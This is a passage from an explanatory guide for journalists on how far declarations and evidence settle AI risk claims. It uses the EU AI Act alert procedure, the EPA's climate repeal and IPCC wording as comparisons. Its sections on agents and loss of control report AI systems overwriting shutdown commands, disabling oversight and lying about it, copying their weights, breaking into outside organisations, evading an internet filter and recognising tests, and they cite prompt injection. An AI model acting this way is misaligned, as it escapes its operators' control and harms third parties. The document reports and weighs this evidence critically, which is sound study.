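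China has named loss of control as a risk in guidance that has no legal force of its own. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024, says that AI systems could acquire outside resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans. This is more explicit than anything China signed at the summits.

### The EU panel's power to issue an alert

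The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, with advice from a scientific panel of 60 experts. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the office a *qualified alert* if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at Union level or meets the Act's conditions for having systemic risk. The alert must identify a contact at the company and set out the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

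The words "concrete" and "identifiable" exclude a general worry about future AI. But "reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, which a warning system needs to work before the harm occurs.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lays down the procedure:

1. Members may prepare an alert on their own initiative, without waiting for a request.
2. A simple majority of all members must vote to issue it, so 31 of the 60 are enough.
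3. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers. It can ask for more information first, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the answer arrives.
4. If the office decides to act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself or order the company to restrict or withdraw it. Otherwise the office closes the alert.

The panel can also correct or withdraw an alert. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

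Since 31 members can outvote 29, an almost evenly divided panel could issue an alert, so journalists should ask for the vote count. An alert would be good evidence that independent experts see a reason to investigate a particular model, but not that they agree the model is dangerous.

An alert by itself imposes no new duty on the company. The Commission makes a formal finding only if it designates the model as one with systemic risk, which it may do after an alert or on its own initiative. It judges the model by criteria such as capabilities, computing power and number of users, and does not have to show that harm is likely. Under the Act, the company can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons that have arisen since the designation.

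No qualified alert was publicly known by late November 2026. The regulation's list of documents that the panel's secretariat must publish does not name alerts, so one could exist without the public knowing. The panel is also new; the Commission appointed its members in June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* reports that they held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. Bengio is a member and also has roles on the two international bodies, so an alert from this panel would not be wholly independent of those bodies' reports.

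The AI Office can investigate without an alert. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that it sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 29 August. After the October meeting, the panel supplied questions for further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, these questions were about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. The lack of an alert therefore does not show that the panel considers the models safe.

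### The 2009 finding on greenhouse gases

American climate law provides the best-documented recent case of a government formally finding a risk and then withdrawing the finding. Section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act requires the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for pollution from new vehicles if she judges that it contributes to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare".

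The EPA has two factual questions to answer under the section: whether the air pollution endangers people, and whether new vehicles contribute to it. The words "reasonably be anticipated" allow the EPA to base a finding on a forecast, without waiting for certainty or for experts to agree unanimously.

Jones Day, in *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026), describes the finding as the direct result of *Massachusetts v. EPA*. In that 2007 case, the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The EPA had given policy reasons for not regulating them, and the Court told it to decide instead whether they endanger public health or welfare. If the science was too uncertain to judge, the agency had to say so.

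The EPA answered in December 2009. It relied mainly on existing assessments by the IPCC, the US Global Change Research Program and the research arm of the National Academies. These assessments described harm from heatwaves, worse smog, floods and rising seas. The agency concluded that six greenhouse gases together endanger current and future generations. It also concluded that emissions from new vehicles "contribute to the greenhouse gas air pollution" (quoted in Akin, *EPA’s Rescission of GHG Endangerment Finding Sets Up a High‑Stakes Legal Fight*, 2026).

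Industry groups and several states challenged the finding, arguing among other things that the EPA should have considered the burden on factories and power stations. Winston & Strawn's *D.C. Circuit Hears Challenges to EPA's GHG Rules* records Judge David Tatel's remark at the hearing that nothing in section 202(a) appeared to let the EPA consider policy factors outside the science. The challengers also complained that the agency had handed its judgement to bodies such as the IPCC. The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments in 2012, holding that the EPA could rely on major assessments and did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" each time it faced a scientific question.

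### The 2025 dispute over the science

In July 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal the finding. It argued mainly that the Clean Air Act had never authorized the finding, but offered doubts about the science as an alternative ground. On the same day the Energy Department published a report that the EPA cited in support.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose the report's five authors, four scientists and an economist, all known for criticizing mainstream climate assessments. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that the warming might do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that American climate policies would have direct effects on the global climate too small to detect. More than 85 scientists published a long rebuttal. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law that requires federal advisory committees to work in the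 open.

The report had almost no value as a measure of expert opinion, because one official, Wright, had picked a small group of authors whose views he could predict. It could still have been right on particular points.

The National Academies started their own review in August 2025 and funded it themselves, avoiding the objection that a sponsor had wanted a particular answer. Their committee reported in September that the 2009 finding was accurate, "has stood the test of time" and is now supported by even stronger evidence. It called the evidence of harm from human-caused greenhouse gases "beyond scientific dispute". The committee took only about six weeks, but scientists had already assessed the subject many times.

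### The repeal and the litigation

The EPA finalized the repeal of its greenhouse gas endangerment finding on 12 February 2026 and dropped the scientific argument for it. Jackson Walker's *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards* (2026) describes a strategy of relying on the agency's statutory authority "rather than debating climate science". The EPA now reads section 202(a)(1) as covering only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, which would exclude gases that do harm by changing the global climate.

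The EPA also invoked the *major questions doctrine* (Nashashibi, 2026, *EPA Rescinds Motor Vehicle GHG Endangerment Finding, Repeals Federal Emissions Standards*). This doctrine requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic or political importance.

The repeal therefore rested on legal interpretation, with one partial exception. The EPA also used modelling to argue that regulating vehicle emissions would be futile, because even eliminating them would make no material difference to the global climate by 2100. This argument concerns how much a policy would achieve and is not evidence against human-caused climate change. The EPA had to assume that emissions cause warming to calculate how little warming the rules would prevent.

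Basing the repeal on law rather than science had practical advantages. The Supreme Court held in 2009, in a case about swearing on television, that an agency must justify a new policy in more detail when it contradicts the agency's earlier findings of fact. A repeal based on science would have had to explain why it rejected both the agency's own 2009 record and the National Academies' report. And if the courts accept that the Act does not cover greenhouse gases from vehicles, a future president could not restore the finding, even with better evidence, unless Congress changed the law.

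Seventeen health and environmental organizations, led by the American Public Health Association, sued on the day the EPA published the repeal. A coalition of states sued later, and 25 Republican-led states joined the case to defend the repeal, according to Courthouse News. *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), an analysis by Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP), examines the tension between the repeal and *Massachusetts v. EPA*. It adds that Congress has never rejected the authority the EPA claimed in 2009 and has built on it in later laws.

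Some challengers objected to the modelling. The Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026) lists four petitions for the EPA to reopen the rule on the grounds that the public had no chance to comment on material behind the futility argument. In July some challengers asked the court to wait 30 days while the EPA dealt with these petitions, and the EPA opposed the request.

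On 5 October the D.C. Circuit refused a request from a group of young people to suspend the repeal (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*). That decision left open whether the repeal is lawful. The judges' eventual ruling on the EPA's legal authority may not address whether greenhouse gases endanger people.

### Reading a declaration or a withdrawal

The Fourth Circuit inferred from the 1969 ban on cigarette advertising that Congress accepted the evidence about smoking. The EPA gave another reason for its 2026 repeal, and the National Academies had just found that the climate evidence was stronger than before, so an editor would be wrong to infer from the repeal that the agency had found that evidence inadequate. The repeal also gives a teacher in England who treats the human cause of warming as settled no reason to change her lesson.

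Ofcom's test is partly political, so it leaves a little more room for doubt, but a broadcaster should still look at what the government disputed. If the EPA had kept its scientific argument, the broadcaster would have had to examine the evidence behind it.

The United States has also withdrawn an official warning about AI. President Biden's October 2023 executive order singled out models that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. President Trump revoked the order, and the duties it imposed, on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed another order, which called existing AI policies barriers to American innovation. Neither of Trump's orders cited new evidence about the three dangers. In July 2025 his administration's AI Action Plan acknowledged that the most powerful systems may pose new national security risks,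 including two that Biden's order had covered, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The United States continued to prefer voluntary measures through 2026. In September, six AI companies signed a White House accord with no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The EU wants a global pact on AI but had not yet won Trump over, according to a November *Financial Times* report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The United States and the EU disagree much more about what to require of companies than about whether advanced AI can be dangerous.

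Governments can also declare an AI risk to be real while experts still disagree about it, as happened at Bletchley. A presenter who reports the declaration has to mention the disagreement too.

A withdrawal can also affect the evidence available later. Vehicle manufacturers no longer have to measure or report greenhouse gas emissions under federal rules, according to J. J. Keller's *EPA reverses Endangerment Finding, scraps GHG emission standards for vehicles* (2026). Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful AI models to give the government their safety test results, a requirement that ended with the order. Since outsiders cannot see a company's unpublished tests, losing such a rule could keep a claim about AI contested for longer.

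## Four AI risk claims tested against the evidence

Because governments can announce or withdraw a warning without new evidence, a presenter has to look at the evidence for the particular claim. Two of the four sample claims are now settled: people use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, and AI agents sometimes take actions their operators have forbidden. The claims about biological weapons and loss of control are still contested. Researchers could test the claim about weapons much better than they have so far, but nobody has a good way to test the claim about loss of control, because it is a forecast of a catastrophe that has never happened.

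The assessments by Bengio and colleagues and by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI touch on all four subjects, but both appeared before July 2026, when AI companies began disclosing break-ins by their own agents.

### Sexual images made without consent

Schools have reported pupils using nudify apps to make and share pornographic images of their classmates, mostly girls. Researchers have also documented people using sexual deepfakes to abuse their partners. Bengio and colleagues cite both and call the occurrence of such harms "well-documented". These cases are enough to settle the claim, which is only that the abuse happens.

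The number of victims is much less certain. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% (about 350 people) said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. If 1% of respondents said yes by mistake, they would account for almost half of that figure. Some victims may be unable to tell whether an image was made with AI or ordinary photo-editing software, and others will never learn that an image of them exists.

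The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. It also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse images online, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2025. The first figure estimates victims and the second counts files the charity's analysts examined, so the two do not conflict. The file count depends partly on how hard the analysts look, and it may include pictures of invented children, which are serious but fall outside this claim.

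Claims about the trend need similar care, because reports can rise when abuse spreads, when victims become more willing to come forward or when journalists become interested. The panel describes AI-generated child abuse material as "increasing exponentially", and an OECD database shows a steep rise since 2021 in reported incidents involving AI-generated content. The often-quoted figure that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic is a proportion, so it does not show whether the number of such videos is growing.

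People faked nude photographs long before AI, which bears on how much AI has added to the abuse but not on whether people now use AI for it. Bengio and colleagues observe that many of the tools are free or cheap, need no technical skill and allow anonymous use, so a large increase is likely. They still find the statistics too limited to show the scale of the problem, and report little expert consensus on how common the abuse is in schools.

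Repeatedly surveying random samples with the same questions would be the best way to find out how common the abuse is. The questions should cover how respondents know that an image exists and that AI produced it. Until such surveys exist, a presenter can state as fact that the abuse happens, but should name the source of any number.

### Agents that break their operators' rules

In one experiment, researchers gave AI models a series of maths problems and told them to shut down partway through. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when their instructions explicitly prohibited this. In another, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs". It disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done.

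Some researchers regard such results as early signs of *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Washoe, a chimpanzee whom two researchers raised almost as their child, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Admirers took this as proof that she could combine words, but nobody had worked out how often such a fitting pair would occur by chance.

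The psychologist Herb Terrace began as an enthusiast. He recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and consisted of repeated demands for an orange. Funders abandoned the field after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming. They say it relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and exaggerates its results. In one much-repeated anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker online and falsely claimed to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested the hiring website and operated the browser.

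They argue that models in the shutdown experiments often received contradictory instructions, to solve as many problems as possible and also to stop. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in the same way without alarming anyone. They also object to words such as "pretending", because a language model can play many parts, just as an actor can play a gangster convincingly without revealing a wish to commit crimes.

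Summerfield and his co-authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and they say they do not dismiss the risk. They also accept some of the results, agreeing that OpenAI's o3 model was hacking when it tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of games in a chess study. But they object that the study's definition of hacking also covered unexpected moves, which may just have been bad moves.

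The critique is persuasive about scheming, but most of it does not apply to the claim about forbidden actions, which attributes no goal or intention to the agent. Its point about contradictory instructions does apply, because if an operator tells a model both to continue and to stop, it is unclear which action the operator has forbidden. The laboratory results alone would therefore leave some room for doubt.

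The incidents of 2026 remove most of it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in an OpenAI test of hacking ability. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. A separate investigation by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, was published as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 of them joined the attack.

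Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three real organizations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past a filter limiting its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the training run.

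Some of these incidents fit the claim better than others. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, so an agent told to attack a practice target may have reached a real one without crossing any limit in its instructions. The September case is clearer, because OpenAI had set the filter in advance and the agent got around it.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face exceeded their instructions even though OpenAI had asked them to hack, because permission to attack one system does not extend to others. Similarly, someone hired to test a bank's security would exceed his orders if he broke into the bank next door, whatever his reasons.

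The reports are also hard to dismiss as advertising. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and METR does not sell AI models. The evidence comes from several organizations and concerns models from two rival companies, so the claim does not depend on any one report.

The UK AI Security Institute has since produced the kind of measurement that Summerfield and his colleagues asked for. It tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, before release in a fully simulated environment, without the model's usual filters against hacking. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

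Those percentages apply to two models under test conditions. They do not show how often agents break rules in ordinary use. Measuring that would require the total number of sessions as well as the number that went wrong, and companies hold those records. Without them, a journalist can say that agents sometimes break rules, but not whether they do so often or rarely.

#### Why the agents did it

METR judged that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This judgment is based on a careful reading of a large record, but the evidence for any inference about motive is weaker than the evidence that the attack took place.

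Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators turn to it for an explanation. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave models a hint to the answer of a test question. The hint often caused the models to switch to the hinted answer, but they mentioned it in their written reasoning in only 20–30% of cases. If written reasoning can omit something that changed the answer, investigators cannot assume that it fully explains why an agent broke a rule.

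An agent may also break a rule because of prompt injection. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites tests in which hidden instructions made widely used coding agents run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Training can also reward the wrong behaviour. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned to go to a place instead of finding a coin. This behaviour can be explained without assuming that the agent had a secret plan.

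Researchers could narrow down the motive by repeating an incident in a closed environment and changing one feature at a time. If agents stopped attacking the scoring system once it no longer affected their results, that would support METR's explanation; if they continued, investigators would need another. Whether agents "scheme" will remain contested until several teams have done such work.

Both assessments support the claim about the act, but with different emphasis. Bengio and colleagues found that models showed rudimentary forms of such behaviour in particular laboratory settings, where they usually failed in basic ways or researchers caught them. The panel wrote that evidence of agents already violating instructions is "accumulating", and that systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions "to avoid being shut down". A teacher could repeat the panel's first statement as fact,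 but the phrase about shutdown suggests a motive that the experiments have not established.

### Whether current models help novices make biological weapons

AI models do very well on written tests of biological knowledge. In one study, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at finding faults in virology procedures. A beginner using the same model might still be unable to carry out those procedures.

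*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public test of whether language models help beginners perform biology tasks. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet alone. The models did not have the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

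Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions without human guidance. They attempted five tasks that together resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Staff judged the results without knowing which group produced them. The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed three central tasks, the "core sequence".

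| Result | AI and internet | Internet only | Success with AI, as a multiple of success without it (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, as observed | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Core sequence, statistical estimate | | | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) |
| A "typical" single task, statistical estimate | | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

A multiple of 1 would mean that AI made no difference. The estimates are higher than the observed result because they combine evidence from all five tasks, and the AI group had the higher success rate in four of them. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after so few people had finished the core sequence.

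The trial was too small to detect anything but a very large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks proved far harder than expected. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

If 6.6 in every 100 novices complete the core sequence with the internet alone, the estimated multiple of 1.32 means that about 9 would do so with AI. The interval runs from about 5, which would mean that AI hinders novices, to about 15, which would more than double the number of people with a dangerous skill. It would therefore be wrong to cite the trial as proof of safety or the figure of 1.4 as proof of danger.

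Some of the detailed results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded in growing cells 68.8% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. It became significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session, but that was one of several comparisons. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late stage has already passed the earlier ones.

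Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners got less help from the models than written tests would predict because they could not recognize wrong answers or did not know what to ask. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Participants who had the models came to see them as less useful as the weeks passed.

The trial could overstate or understate the risk of a real attack. It supplied a working laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and it did not require anyone to combine the tasks into one project. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models are now more than a year old. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

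Other evidence is also inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed". They cite an Anthropic study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks standing in for acquiring a weapon, and earlier studies that found little or no effect. Some experts think the need for equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures still stops most novices. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says only that advanced AI "may" allow novices to misuse biotechnology.

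Developers' reports from 2026 give more cause for concern, but about well-resourced groups, which may already employ trained biologists, rather than about novices. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. No comparable laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models was publicly known by early October 2026.

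A better trial would be expensive but possible. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. They would have to use current models, and a second team with different funders should repeat the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped pay for the 2025 trial but had no authority over its design. Experts would also need to agree beforehand on how large an effect counts as "material", which they have not done.

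Even then, some of the evidence would stay secret. Treaties and national security laws limit what researchers may test, and researchers withhold some results that could help an attacker. Critics cannot respond to evidence they haven't seen, so the claim may remain contested in public after officials with access to the secret results have reached a conclusion.

### Catastrophic loss of control

The argument that AI systems could escape human control starts from behaviour researchers have already observed in weak forms. Models have disabled simulated oversight, and in at least one experiment a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) to a new server. Training methods cannot guarantee that a system will pursue the goals its developers intend. If much more capable future systems behaved this way, and companies gave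 them access to important networks, people might be unable to stop them.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that expert opinion on the likelihood of this "varies greatly". They found that the systems they reviewed lacked the necessary capabilities, partly because agents lost track of long tasks and could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. The date of that finding matters because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) estimates that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete half of a set of tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Completing half of such tasks is still very different from surviving a determined attempt to shut the system down.

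The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used more urgent language in July, writing that the risk of losing control of agents "grows significantly" as people give them more independence, and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. Neither statement gives a probability. A risk grows significantly whether it rises from one in a million to one in a thousand or from 5% to 50%. The panel's words therefore do not contradict the finding that experts disagree, and an editor should not quote them as settling the matter.

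Sceptics have several reasons for doubt. Yann LeCun, for example, called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). If he is right, making today's systems larger will not produce one that could outwit everyone trying to stop it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely more on how people use technology. They argue that a system has to work reliably in minor roles before anyone trusts it with important ones, so one that badly misread its instructions would fail long before it controlled anything vital. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

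Those who fear catastrophe reply that a system might behave well in minor roles only because it can detect when people are testing it. Summerfield and colleagues urge caution here too, because a model that can tell transcripts of tests from those of real conversations may not apply that distinction to its own situation. But while researchers were testing o3, it wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, which is more direct evidence. This evidence weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument but does not refute it, because companies can also watch how a system behaves in real use.

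The break-in at Hugging Face partly supports both sides. Hundreds of agents attacked the company, and OpenAI took a week to trace the attack to them, which suggests that oversight can fail badly. But people did notice, and OpenAI contained the agents. The incident shows that agents can get out of a test environment, but not that they could prevent people from regaining control.

#### Evidence about an event that has never happened

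The absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence of safety. Suppose a worried expert puts the yearly chance of one at 1% and a sceptic puts it at 0.01%. The worried expert would then give a 96% chance of four years without a catastrophe, and the sceptic would give 99.96%, so four years without one fit both views almost equally well. They are even weaker evidence if both experts mean future systems far more capable than those of the past four years.

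Engineers who assess rare disasters often divide them into steps, estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these chances together. For loss of control, the steps could be the capability, the propensity and the opportunity that Bengio and colleagues describe. Someone who estimates these at 90%, 80% and 70% gets an overall chance of about 50%, while someone who estimates them at 50%, 20% and 10% gets 1%. The overall chances differ by a factor of about 50, although the estimates for any single step differ by a factor of seven at most.

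Dividing the forecast up is still useful because researchers can collect evidence on each part. Controlled tests can show whether a system is able to resist shutdown, and records from real use can show how often it tries. The case for a substantial risk would become much stronger if independent teams repeatedly found that leading systems could defeat the best available controls, and weaker if developers could demonstrate that their controls work even against a system trained to defeat them. Neither result would give a precise probability for the rest of the century.

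Some narrower statements already have stronger support. Bengio and colleagues say that making AI systems reliably pursue intended goals is an open scientific problem, and the panel says there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions. A presenter can report both statements without implying that disaster is likely, since people use many technologies that come without guarantees.

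### What a presenter may say

The table applies to what was publicly known in early October 2026, and newer models could change the entries on agents and biological weapons.

| Subject | State flatly | State with a qualification | Present only alongside opposing views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | People use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent | Estimates of the number of victims, with the source and method | How much AI has added to abuse that older tools already allowed |
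| Forbidden actions | AI agents sometimes take actions their operators have forbidden | Rates of rule-breaking, with the model and test conditions | That agents break rules because they are scheming |
| Biological weapons | A 2025 trial found no significant difference in how many novices completed its core tasks with AI | That newer models could help well-resourced groups, as a developer's own judgement | That current models do, or do not, materially help novices make biological weapons |
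| Loss of control | Experts disagree greatly about how likely it is | That reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking, as the UN panel's finding | That future AI has, or lacks, a substantial chance of causing a catastrophic loss of control |

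## How findings of agreement are worded and how the public reads them

Experts can agree on a finding and still word it so loosely that lay readers cannot tell whether it is settled. The IPCC tries to prevent this with *calibrated language*, a fixed set of terms tied to stated levels of confidence or probability. The AI assessment bodies mostly use ordinary phrases such as "may" and "some experts". Even carefully worded findings can be misunderstood, because readers misjudge probability words, and press officers and headline writers leave out qualifications.

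### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC can label a finding in two ways. *Confidence* describes how well supported the finding is, and *likelihood* gives the probability of an outcome.

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells authors to set a confidence level by rating the evidence as limited, medium or robust and, separately, the agreement as low, medium or high. Better evidence and wider agreement give higher confidence, on a five-level scale from "very low" to "very high". The IPCC's 2007 report had defined "very high confidence" as at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, but the 2010 guidance dropped the numbers and warned authors not to treat confidence as a probability.

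Likelihood does have numbers. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* from 2021 defines the terms as follows:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
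| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 97% probability is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely". Authors should choose the most precise term they can defend. When the evidence is overwhelming, the guidance allows them to state the finding as fact, without a label.

Readers can easily mistake low confidence for low probability. A panel's low confidence in every forecast of an AI catastrophe would mean that the forecasts rest on poor evidence, but a catastrophe could still be quite probable. A headline such as "Scientists have low confidence in AI catastrophe" would lead almost all readers to think a catastrophe is unlikely.

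### From "discernible" to "unequivocal"

In 1990 the IPCC's first report said scientists were unlikely to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for a decade or more. The IPCC's later reports expressed steadily greater certainty.

| Year | What the IPCC concluded | Stated certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | No fixed scale |
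| 2001 | Greenhouse gases caused most of the previous 50 years' warming | Likely (then 66–90%) |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases from human activity caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Very likely (over 90%) |
| 2013 | Human influence was the dominant cause of the warming since the mid-20th century | Extremely likely (95–100%) |
| 2021 | Human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | "Unequivocal", stated as fact |

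The 1995 sentence was the hardest to agree on. Government delegates met in Madrid that November to approve the summary, and those from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait pressed for weaker wording. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe a long argument over which adjective to use, which ended when IPCC chairman Bert Bolin suggested "discernible".

A second dispute concerned the chapter that supported the sentence. After the Madrid meeting, its lead author, Benjamin Santer, revised the text to answer reviewers' comments and removed a concluding summary because no other chapter had one. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting peer review. He listed deleted sentences, including one saying that no study had shown clear evidence that greenhouse gases caused the observed changes. Santer and about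 40 colleagues replied that the revisions followed IPCC rules and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length.

Seitz had been president of the National Academy of Sciences and had later overseen research funding for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds. His history is a reason for suspicion, but his question about the missing sentences still needed an answer. Santer answered it, and outsiders would have found his explanation more convincing if they could have seen each change beside the comment that prompted it. The IPCC now publishes reviewers' comments and authors' answers, which makes such accusations much easier to check.

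The IPCC raised its certainty across the statements in the table, but it also changed the claim. Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, which compares the last two summaries, calls the new headline statement on human influence perhaps the most prominent change. That 2021 sentence, in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements*, says only that humans have warmed the planet, while the 2013 sentence said that they were the dominant cause. Someone who believed that nature caused 60% of the warming could accept the 2021 sentence but not the 2013 one.

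The 2021 report gave the size of the effect elsewhere, estimating that people had warmed the Earth's surface by about 1.07°C since the late 19th century (likely range 0.8°C to 1.3°C), which is practically all of the observed warming. So the IPCC had not weakened its finding, but a reader who compared only the headline sentences could not know that.

An AI panel that reports every year will have the same problem. If it wrote one year that agents "have violated instructions" and the next that they "evade human control", readers might infer a trend when the panel had only switched to a different claim. The panel should repeat the old sentence with its updated confidence level before adding a new one.

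### "May" and "some experts" in the AI reports

The report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no fixed scale for confidence or likelihood. It relies heavily on the word "may", which it applies to claims with very different amounts of evidence. The panel writes that AI models "may understand when they are being tested", which researchers have measured in experiments. It also writes that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which is a forecast of something that has never happened.

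The panel is also vague about disagreement. In a passage on elections, it says that "some experts" associate recent cases with AI-enabled interference while others contest this, but it doesn't say how many experts are on each side, which cases they disagree about or what evidence divides them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses ordinary descriptions. It calls harm from sexual deepfakes "well-documented" and the evidence on biological uplift "mixed", and it says opinion on loss of control "varies greatly". These words are more informative than "may" because they describe the evidence or the level of agreement, as the IPCC's confidence scale does. But nobody has defined them, so a reader cannot tell whether "well-documented" is stronger than "robust", or whether next year's authors will use either word in the same way.

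Rewriting the panel's sentence about catastrophic outcomes shows how much it leaves out. As it stands, anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe above zero can accept it. A calibrated version would need this form:

> If developers adopt no better safeguards than they had in mid-2026, there is a P% chance that AI systems will kill at least N people by year Y (confidence level C).

The report gives none of the four values and does not specify whether deliberate misuse counts, or whether N should include people who die in many small incidents. The Delphi study's average of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities cannot simply replace P, because that panel used its own date and definition of catastrophe, and its members disagreed sharply.

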